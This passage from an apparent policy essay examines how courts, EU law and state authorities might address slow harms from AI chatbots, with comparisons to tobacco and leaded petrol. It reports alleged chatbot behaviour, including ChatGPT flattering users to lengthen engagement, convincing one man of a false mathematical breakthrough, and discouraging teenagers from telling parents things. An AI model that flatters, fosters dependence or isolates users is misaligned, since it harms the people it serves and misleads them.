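The third suit, over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon with no history of mental illness, comes closest to a claim of value erosion. His family alleges that philosophical conversations with a chatbot over three months convinced him that a good life was impossible. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. The suit is possible because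 Habib died, and his parents would have had little to sue for if he had only become more pessimistic.

No jury has yet tested any of the claims against OpenAI in these coordinated cases.

### Is a chatbot a product, and does Section 230 protect it?

Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A service provider can still be liable for negligence, as Kaley's case shows, but the plaintiff has to prove that the provider behaved unreasonably.

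The companies' other main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from most liability for content that other people provide. (They may also raise a constitutional free speech defence.) The main rulings so far are these:

| Court and case | Is it a product? | Does Section 230 block the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court in Florida, *Garcia* (Character.AI) | Yes, for defects in the app | No ruling |
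| San Francisco, No. 5431 (ChatGPT) | No ruling found | No ruling found |
| Los Angeles, K.G.M. (Instagram and YouTube) | No, but negligence claims could proceed | No, for claims about design |
| Federal court in northern California, social media cases | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature |
| Massachusetts' highest court, the state's suit over Instagram | Not at issue | No, for claims about design |

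*Garcia* appears to be the main ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, but it is a trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts need not follow. In April 2026 another federal judge let a suit against OpenAI over two deaths proceed. That decision, however, concerned the overlap with state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

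Section 230 is probably a weaker defence for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot composes its own answers. A company could reply that the answers come from text other people wrote and from the user's prompts, but the company chose how to train the model.

Separating design from content may be harder for a chatbot than for social media. In Kaley's trial, the judge told jurors to ignore the posts and videos she had seen and consider only features such as autoplay. A jury could not judge ChatGPT's flattery that way, because the flattery consists of words. The judge in *Garcia* drew a similar line, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Ruth would argue that her assistant's training was defective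 because it rewarded agreement, and the company would reply that she was complaining about content, in this case an opinion of her sister.

National Law Review raises a related problem for design claims. Developers don't program a model's individual answers and can't fully explain them, so it may be hard to identify a design that would have prevented a particular answer. This defence is stronger against a claim about one strange reply than against a claim about a tendency, such as flattery. If the company tested a less flattering version and rejected it, that would be good evidence that a safer design was available.

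### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will give users a strict liability claim that expressly covers software. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The preamble states that information is not a product, so a company could still argue that the claim is about what the chatbot told the user and not about the software.

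The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn after release. The company remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls.

The rules on evidence should help people who sue over slow harm. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include A/B tests and records of the model's training. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A finding that a chatbot breached the AI Act's ban on manipulation could therefore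 make later private claims easier.

Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company has to rebut the presumption. This could matter a great deal in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact rather than find it more probable than not.

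A company can defend itself by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. Proving that the company itself did not know about the defect is not enough. But if no company measures the long-term effects of chatbots, scientific knowledge of these effects may stay poor enough for the defence to succeed.

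The Directive's main limitation is its definition of damage, which covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, which the preamble describes as damage that affects a person's general state of health and may require treatment. Purely financial loss does not count.

Its time limits are relatively generous. A claimant has three years to sue after they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. For a chatbot released in January 2027, most claims would expire in January 2037, or in January 2052 if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new expiry period for the modified product.

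The longer period helps victims, but a payment 25 years away does little to deter a company.

### Three claimants

Suppose Carla and Piotr have each used an AI product for four years, and they and Jonas are considering suing, either in California or under the new Directive. Assume the relevant law covers the product in each case.

Carla gradually stopped seeing her friends while using a companion chatbot, and last year a psychiatrist diagnosed her with depression. Both places recognise depression as an injury, so her case depends on whether the chatbot was defective and whether it caused her illness. Suppose eight in 100 heavy users of the chatbot develop depression, compared with five in 100 similar people who don't use it. The chance that the chatbot caused her illness is then three in eight, or 37.5%, which is too low to prove causation.

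However, Carla also has records of her own conversations, and her chances improve if they show the chatbot discouraging her from going out in the weeks before she became ill. The odds that the chatbot caused her illness start at three to five. To bring them above even, she needs evidence that is more than 1.67 times as likely to exist if the chatbot caused her depression as if it did not. That is not a demanding threshold, and chat records are much better evidence of a product's effect on a user than the evidence Kaley had. Under the Directive, Carla could also ask for the company's internal tests and might benefit from a presumption.

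Piotr, 45, is a translator who has let an AI assistant write all his first drafts. He now translates slowly and badly without it, and a client that forbids AI has dropped him, which costs him €15,000 a year. The experiments on lost skill described earlier make his story plausible. But he isn't ill and his loss is purely financial, so he would probably lose under the Directive, and in California for much the same reason. He might have a consumer law claim if the company had advertised that its assistant improves users' skills. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that some American states have included harm to critical thinking in their suits against OpenAI, but those are actions by public authorities.

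Jonas has no diagnosis and no financial loss, so he would have no injury to claim for if he sued. If he started using a chatbot in 2027, the year it was released, and became depressed 12 years later, the Directive's 25-year limit could still allow him to claim, provided that the company still existed.

| Claimant | Recognised injury | Biggest obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, who has depression | Yes | Showing that the chatbot caused it | A realistic chance, better with chat records |
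| Piotr, who has lost a skill | Probably not | His loss is only financial | Probably loses |
| Jonas, whose values have shifted | No | He is healthy and content | Loses |

A company that expected these results would have a reason to prevent depression among its users, but much less reason to prevent isolation that doesn't lead to illness. Its best strategy might even be to train a chatbot that keeps isolated people cheerful.

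### Could companies pay for monitoring?

Some American courts let people who are not yet ill recover the cost of medical tests. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court ruled on a suit by people who had drunk water contaminated with carcinogens from a landfill. It held that such plaintiffs can recover the cost of tests that their exposure has made reasonably necessary. Courts consider how much the exposure raised the risk, how serious the disease is and whether early detection would help.

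A claim like this could make a company pay for slow harm much sooner, before anyone became ill, and every exposed user might qualify. Suppose a court ordered the company to pay for $40 of screening per user each year for five years, starting next year. That would cost $151.63 per user in present value, while the harmful feature in the first section earned $53.35. A 35% chance of such an order would therefore make the feature unprofitable, compared with the 57% chance needed for ordinary damages in year eight.

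But courts have good reasons to be cautious. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused to award a lump sum for monitoring to a healthy railway worker exposed to asbestos, partly because millions of people might bring similar claims and leave less money for those who were seriously ill. In 2008, the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected monitoring claims by Vioxx users because they had no physical injury. AI companies would face far more potential claims. The EU's Directive would probably not cover monitoring for a healthy user either, because it requires damage.

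Monitoring is also only useful for a condition that can be detected. A doctor can screen heavy users of companion chatbots for depression and treat it early. No comparable test exists for value erosion, and even if a test existed, Jonas would not want treatment. A claim for monitoring could therefore help Carla before she became ill, but would do little directly for Piotr or Jonas.

A settlement over monitoring could be more useful if it paid for research as well as individual tests. In 2001 residents of Ohio and West Virginia sued the chemical company DuPont because PFOA, a substance used to make Teflon, had entered their drinking water. DuPont agreed to fund a study in which about 69,000 people gave health information and most also gave blood. It also agreed that if three independent epidemiologists found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, it would not dispute that PFOA could cause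 that disease. By 2012 they had found probable links to six diseases. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, paid about $671 million to settle some 3,550 claims.

A settlement with an AI company could similarly fund the randomised study described earlier and bind the company to accept its findings. The study could measure isolation and lost skills as well as illness, and regulators could use the results even where no individual could sue. DuPont's case took 16 years, which is too long to deter much. A chatbot study could be faster because the company already has records of how much each person used its product. But a company would agree to fund one only under pressure from a plaintiff with a strong claim, so research that might help Jonas would depend on someone like Carla suing first.

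## Lawsuits and penalties brought by public authorities

A public authority can act without waiting for someone like Carla to sue. Every American state has a consumer protection law against deceptive or unfair business practices, and the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can usually enforce it without identifying an injured user.

A deception claim is about what a company told people. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state has to prove that a safety statement was misleading, but not that Ruth read it or lost money because of it. An unfairness claim is about what the company did. It usually requires injury, but the state can prove injury to users as a group. Carla could not prove from statistics alone that the chatbot caused her depression, but a state could use the same statistics to show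 that the chatbot caused three extra cases in every 100 heavy users.

Penalties for each violation also work well when a company does a small amount of harm to each of many people. Hardly anyone would sue over a loss of $200, but a state could seek $400 million in one lawsuit if the law allowed a $200 penalty for each of two million users.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a similar national law. Under its test, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

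1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury. In the 1980s the pest control company Orkin raised yearly fees for about 207,000 customers whose contracts had promised a fixed price. It took in more than $7 million, or about $34 from each customer, and a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was unfair. But the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm usually does not make a practice unfair.

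An authority acting for users like Ruth would therefore have a stronger case arguing about money than about friendship. About 30,000 people renewed because the assistant she uses had become more agreeable, each paying $36 for another year, or about $1.08 million in total. The company would reply that these customers enjoyed the product and could have cancelled in any month. The authority could answer that customers could not avoid a risk nobody had told them about. It would still need evidence that the flattery did them more harm than good, which the company's A/B test does not provide because it measured only renewals.

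The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, and must instead obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. Facebook's $5 billion federal privacy penalty in 2019 was for breaking an order from 2012.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into the effects of companion chatbots on children, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for harm and how they make money from engagement. The FTC appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. Its similar study of social media and video streaming took almost four years, so the delay is not unusual.

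### Meta's settlement with the states

In 2023, 42 state attorneys general sued Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to make teenagers use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A trial of four states' claims began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing.

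Early reports, such as Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), put Meta's settlement at $17 billion. Later reports gave a higher figure because Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. New Mexico and Florida are the only states that joined neither agreement.

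Meta may never pay the full $18 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Meta's own accounting, the company guaranteed $12.7 billion and will pay the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching limits and pay a matching share. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) adds that Meta has ten years to pay the $12 billion guaranteed in the main agreement.

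The full $18 billion is 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, but the delay in paying makes the settlement much cheaper. If Meta pays the guaranteed $12 billion in equal yearly instalments, they are worth $7.4 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, or about 13 days of revenue. A fairer comparison is with what Meta earns from young people. Researchers at Harvard's school of public health estimated that Instagram alone made about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. On that estimate, $7.4 billion is roughly a year and a half of Instagram's income from American minors.

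The amount Meta would have owed if it had lost at trial is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court had counted one violation for each of two million teenage users, California alone could have asked for $5 billion, and 29 states had claims in the Oakland case. Meta probably settled for much less than the maximum, though judges rarely award the maximum.

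### Time limits, design changes and audits

According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta has to limit teenagers' daily time on its apps and their access at night, hide like counts by default, and offer a chronological, non-personalised feed. It must also remove some cosmetic surgery filters and add prompts against excessive use. Within a year, it has to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. If its rivals accept equivalent rules, Meta will tighten the limits on daily and night-time use. TikTok and YouTube would have to match a daily limit of one hour.

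The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, although that feature was central to Kaley's case. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law also objects that it relies too much on parents and does too little about the algorithms that keep children on the apps.

An independent auditor, approved by both Meta and the states, will check compliance. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and will report to the states every year for five years, according to The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*. A committee of up to six attorneys general will oversee the work. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

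This is much stronger than a promise from Meta to check itself. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers are unlikely to see the data. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants someone independent to measure the harm young people experience. An audit could confirm that all the time limits work but miss harm that continues within the permitted hour.

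Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules, even though their agreement would cost Meta another $5.3 billion. It presumably fears losing teenagers to apps with fewer limits. The condition about industry-wide adoption could lapse if a new app attracted at least five million teenagers for half an hour a day over four months. The settlement addresses a problem Shavell identified, that a careful company may lose customers to careless ones, but the solution depends partly on Meta's competitors.

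### New Mexico's cases against Meta

New Mexico won its first case against Meta before the other states' settlement with the company. The state alleged that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. On 24 March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. In August a court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the other states' settlement weaker than what his state sought.

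A separate New Mexico case, about privacy, shows how large penalties can be. It followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm harvested Facebook data to target political advertising around the 2016 election. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer law 43,899,720 times by misleading users about subjects such as their data and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that each violation carried a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of $219 billion. The judge reduced this to $25 billion in October.

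| Outcome for Meta | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico child-safety verdict | $375 million | 0.2% |
| New Mexico fund for young people | $567 million | 0.3% |
| States' settlement, guaranteed part | $12.7 billion | 6.3% |
| States' settlement, maximum | $18 billion | 9.0% |
| New Mexico privacy penalty | $25 billion | 12.4% |

The privacy penalty comes to about $569 per violation, or nearly $12,000 for each of New Mexico's roughly 2.1 million residents. The harmful feature in the first section earned $53.35 per user. A 10% chance of paying $569 per user ten years later would cost its maker about $22 per user today, too little to make it drop the feature. At $12,000 per user, the same chance would cost $463, far more than enough. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether a court counts one violation per user or 20.

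*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal and that its chief legal officer called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Meta's shares rose 2% after the ruling. Investors may expect Meta to win its appeal or pay much less, so it is too early to assume that Meta will pay the full $25 billion.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

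On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman personally. It makes ten claims, including unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance (a harm to the community's health or safety). Much of it concerns suicides, shootings and children's data, but it also describes all three forms of slow harm fairly closely.

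Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so that people would have longer conversations with it, which gave the company training data and sold subscriptions. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of flattery, because "yes" may be the correct answer. The case of Allan Brooks is more persuasive. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a mathematical breakthrough and told him to buy a subscription to develop it, which he did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

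The allegation of deliberate design will be hard to prove, since OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of April 2025 to a training method that relied too much on users' ratings. But Florida doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to manipulate anyone. State law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. What OpenAI knew after April 2025 may therefore matter more than what it originally intended.

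Florida makes a similar claim about dependence. It alleges that ChatGPT presents itself as a friend, uses "I" and emotional language, suggests ways to continue a conversation, and remembers personal details by default. The state cites the MIT trial that linked time spent with ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence, but leaves out that the researchers did not randomly assign how long participants used it.

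The most unusual claim is Florida's allegation that ordinary use weakens people's ability to think critically. Under that theory, a lost skill like Piotr's would be an injury to consumers, even though he would probably lose a private suit. Florida's main evidence is an MIT Media Lab study in which people who wrote essays with AI showed weaker brain connectivity, and 83% could not accurately quote what they had just written. The study had only 54 participants, and someone who barely remembers an essay has not necessarily lost the ability to write one. Florida also cites research by Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft as showing that heavy AI use weakens judgement, but that research was a survey of how much effort workers thought they were making. A court would probably want evidence more like the experiments that measured what people could do after they lost access to AI.

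Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI might do little about these harms even if the state wins everything it asks for. The state wants a general order against unfair practices, but its specific requests concern warnings and data from children under 13. It does not ask the court to make OpenAI test for flattery or measure dependence.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also describe sycophancy and imitation of emotion as ways to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence.

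Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends the same things, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). According to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), Nebraska relies partly on a law about the design of online services for children. It therefore may not have to base its whole case on allegations of misleading statements.

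OpenAI responds that it has built safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders, and that in August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds, so even 15 minutes can affect a teenager's development. The average also shows little about how long the heaviest users spend on it. OpenAI says much less about adults whose judgement or skills may suffer than it does about teenagers.

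As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these nine suits. Florida sued quickly, about 13 months after the sycophantic update, but a suit deters a company only if the company expects to lose or settle.

### Documents, insiders and false promises

Evidence from inside Meta helped the states reach their settlement. The day before Meta settled, lawyers asked the head of Instagram about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. We can't tell whether the questioning prompted the settlement, but Meta had an obvious reason to avoid several more weeks of it.

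Florida has less evidence of this kind. Its complaint relies on journalism, testimony from other cases and statements by former employees to allege that OpenAI cut the safety testing of GPT-4o from months to a week, and that it gave a safety team 1% to 2% of the company's computing power after promising 20%. This evidence could help prove that OpenAI misled people about its commitment to safety. But the safety team worked on keeping future AI under human control, and nothing in the complaint shows that OpenAI had measured users' dependence or loss of skills and hidden the results.

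The complaint leaves out stronger evidence that journalists had already reported. In OpenAI's A/B test, users of the sycophantic version were more likely to return each day, and the later "Code Orange" memo set a target for daily users. Evidence like this links the company's commercial interests to the behaviour that harmed people. States can demand more of it before they sue. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, reports that a group of states served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June. However, states cannot use a subpoena to obtain long-term studies that a company never carried out.

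A deception claim also needs a statement specific enough to be false. The judge in New Mexico's privacy case found that Facebook had told users they controlled their data when they did not. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is much harder to disprove, and courts often treat such language as ordinary boasting. Florida has a better chance with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", because researchers can test that claim by opening a teen account.

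### Companies that promise nothing

A company could avoid some of these claims by making no promises about safety. In a 1984 case against the tractor maker International Harvester, the FTC decided that the company's silence about a rare danger from hot fuel was not deceptive. It still found the silence unfair, because farmers had no way of knowing about the danger and warning them would have cost little. A company that keeps quiet about dependence could also lose an unfairness case, but only if the authority proved a substantial injury.

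Florida's law counts misleading omissions as deception, so companies get less protection from staying silent. The state also treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language as false representations by OpenAI. On this theory, a company could be liable if its companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it has missed them, even if the company promised nothing in its advertising. But a judge may doubt that a reasonable adult would believe the chatbot, especially if the app repeatedly tells users that they are talking to an AI.

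No AI company seems to promise that its assistant will leave people's values unchanged, so deception claims are poorly suited to value erosion. An unfairness claim would have to treat a change in values as a substantial injury and weigh it against the user's enjoyment. If Jonas lived in Florida, the attorney general could sue without his help, but the company could still call him to testify that he is content.

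### What adults gain

Meta's settlement gives adults little direct protection. Its time limits and other main design changes apply to teenagers, and the states can spend the money on after-school and youth mental health programmes. The age checks could even make it easier for Meta to keep its most engaging features for adults. The settlement also does not address whether teenagers' own values have changed.

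Adults may benefit indirectly, since some teenagers may keep better habits when they grow up. Jennifer King of Stanford expects AI developers to have less time to prepare for young users than social media companies had. The nine suits against OpenAI could do more for adults, because they allege that ChatGPT deceives them and weakens their critical thinking. If those allegations survive, the states could insist on changes to the version adults use.

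A settlement can also include terms that no legislature has passed. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan observes that the Meta agreement speeds up teen-safety rules that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. Critics can fairly object that a few officials and one company should not negotiate rules for a whole industry in private. That objection is weaker when a settlement requires a company to gather evidence than when it limits what adults may use. The states could, for example, require OpenAI to pay for a three-year randomised study of adult users and let independent researchers publish the results. Legislators could then decide what to do about any harm found.

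## How law corrected the slow harms of tobacco and leaded petrol

Some slow harms take decades. Even a three-year study of ChatGPT users would be short by comparison, and no law on AI is old enough to show results on that scale. Tobacco and leaded petrol have much longer histories. Both did damage that appeared years after exposure, and the companies that sold them disputed the evidence for as long as they could. The law eventually reduced both harms a great deal. These two successes may give too hopeful a picture, though, because historians can't study a slow harm that nobody noticed.

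### Tobacco from 1950 to 1998

German researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939 and 1943, but scientists writing in English rarely cited them, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. The evidence that changed minds began to appear in 1950. That year, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study that compared people with and without lung cancer and found a strong association with smoking, according to *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States. Other researchers then followed large groups over time. In 1954 the American Cancer Society announced that heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers, as CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) recounts.

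By then the tobacco companies had agreed on a joint strategy. They founded a research committee, whose first head publicly cast doubt on the evidence. Americans smoked slightly less in 1953 and 1954, but then smoked more than ever, reaching about 4,400 cigarettes per adult per year in the early 1960s.

In 1962 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, began assembling a committee of ten scientists to review the evidence on smoking. He let the tobacco industry strike names from the list of candidates, which made the committee's conclusion harder to dismiss. In 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A year later Congress required a warning on every cigarette pack, but only that smoking "may be hazardous". The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission for four years from making new rules on cigarette advertising.

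*Association of a major tobacco tax increase in California* reports that adult smoking fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 11.5% in 2021. The table also includes figures from national health surveys for the years between, and from a Gallup poll for 1954.

| Year | Event | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | First large follow-up studies, and first suits by smokers | About 45% |
| 1965 | Congress requires a warning on packs | 42% |
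| 1970 | Congress bans broadcast advertising from 1971 | 37% |
| 1988 | Surgeon General declares nicotine addictive | 28% |
| 1998 | Companies settle with 46 states | 24% |
| 2009 | Congress lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes | 21% |
| 2021 | Twelve years after the FDA gained its powers | 11.5% |

Smokers sued tobacco companies for four decades and collected no damages. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, came closest. She sued in 1983, and in 1988 a jury awarded her widower $400,000, but an appeal court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal law on warning labels, which required only a weak warning, barred claims that the companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969. A federal law requiring chatbots to display reminders could protect AI companies in the same way, unless Congress wrote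 into it that users can still sue.

The states did better. From 1993 they sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, so no single patient had to prove what had caused their cancer. In the 1998 settlement the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards and branded merchandise. That settlement and a separate one in Minnesota also made tens of millions of pages of the companies' internal documents public.

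### What reduced smoking

About three fifths of the fall in smoking between 1965 and 2021 came before the settlement. The CDC acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed, because many overlapped.

The evidence is best for taxes. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Monograph 21* (2020), a tax that raises cigarette prices by 10% cuts tobacco use by 2.5% to 5% in most countries. *Impact of cigarette taxes on smoking prevalence from 2001-2015* found that American states with larger tax rises tended to see larger falls in smoking, though it did not control for other policies. *The association between smoking behaviors and prices and taxes per cigarette pack* notes that some studies have found weak effects or none. Taxes probably work best at stopping people from starting to smoke. The *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* assumes that a 10%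 price rise cuts smoking by 6% among those aged 14 to 17, but only 1% among those aged 35 to 64.

The same model assumes that a strictly enforced workplace smoking ban cuts smoking by 6%. Bans became politically possible once researchers showed that smoke harms bystanders, because smokers could no longer say that the risk was theirs alone. *Stuck in Neutral* credits taxes and smoke-free laws with part of the 8 million early deaths the country avoided between 1964 and 2014.

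Doctors could judge the evidence against smoking for themselves, and they responded quickly. The share who smoked fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964. In 1966, only 40% of the public regarded smoking as a major cause of lung cancer. Anti-smoking advertisements, which were given free airtime from 1967 to 1970, probably reduced smoking, because consumption fell while they ran and rose again after they stopped.

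The settlement worked partly as a tax. The main companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, and their yearly payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell. The money went to state governments, which soon cut their spending on tobacco control.

These measures changed how many people smoked, and where, but did not make the cigarette much safer. The FDA gained power to regulate the cigarette itself 59 years after Doll and Hill's study. University researchers, a charity and government scientists had produced the decisive evidence on cancer, while the lawsuits revealed what the companies had known.

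### Leaded petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it cheaply stopped engines from knocking. Workers who made the additive soon died of lead poisoning, but the companies blamed careless work practices. For the next 50 years, the lead industry was the main funder of research on lead and health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) explains that most published studies of leaded petrol therefore favoured the industry. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first federal limits as young officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and they say colleagues left them alone because nobody expected them to succeed.

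The EPA proposed limits on lead in petrol in 1972. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued to force a decision, and in October 1973 the court gave the agency 30 days to decide. The EPA (1973) then ordered refiners to reduce lead from the usual two or three grams per gallon to 0.6 grams by 1978, at an estimated cost of less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Manufacturers of the additive challenged the rule and won in January 1975, but the full appeal court reversed that decision in March 1976.

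The agency acted before anyone had convincingly shown that low levels of lead reduce children's intelligence. It relied on early changes in the blood and on lead in roadside dust, and it read the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without irrefutable proof of harm. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published the landmark study in 1979. He measured lead in children's discarded baby teeth and found that children with more lead did worse on tests of intelligence and language, though none had symptoms of poisoning. In 1991 two psychologists who had testified for the industry accused him of scientific misconduct. A university committee unanimously cleared him, according to an account published with *The Case of Deborah Rice* (Needleman, 2008).

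*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies. Children with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 7 IQ points lower than those with 2.4, after adjustment for the mother's IQ, the home and other factors. More than half of that loss occurred below 10 micrograms, the threshold health agencies then used for excessive exposure. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of living Americans by a combined 824 million points. That is about 2.6 points each, or 0.17 standard deviations, which is too little for a parent to have noticed in one child.

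Lead disappeared from petrol only partly because of concern for children's intelligence. Lead also ruined catalytic converters, which most new cars needed from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute most of the decline in lead to drivers replacing their old cars. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the lead limits. New health evidence and some large refiners helped to stop this; the refiners had already paid for the new equipment and didn't want smaller rivals to avoid the expense. The EPA (1985) cut the lead limit for leaded petrol by about 90%, and Congress banned lead in fuel for road vehicles from 1996.

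In the late 1970s nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By the early 1990s fewer than 5% did, as Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Bans on lead in paint and plumbing helped, but blood lead fell almost in step with lead in petrol.

The first federal health limit on leaded petrol came about 50 years after the first deaths, and the ban came more than 20 years after that. Regulation changed the product, and university and government scientists supplied the evidence. Hardly anyone appears to have received compensation for lost intelligence, and it is difficult to see how a child could have proved how many IQ points they had lost to lead.

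### Corrective taxes

A corrective tax, which Shavell would use to supplement liability, turns a product's expected harm into a business cost like wages. The economist Arthur Pigou developed the idea in 1920 for harm to third parties, such as smoke from a factory. Slow value harm falls mainly on users, who may already allow for some of it when they decide what a product is worth. The tax should therefore cover harm to other people, plus whatever harm to themselves users overlook:

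t = e + (1 − a) × h

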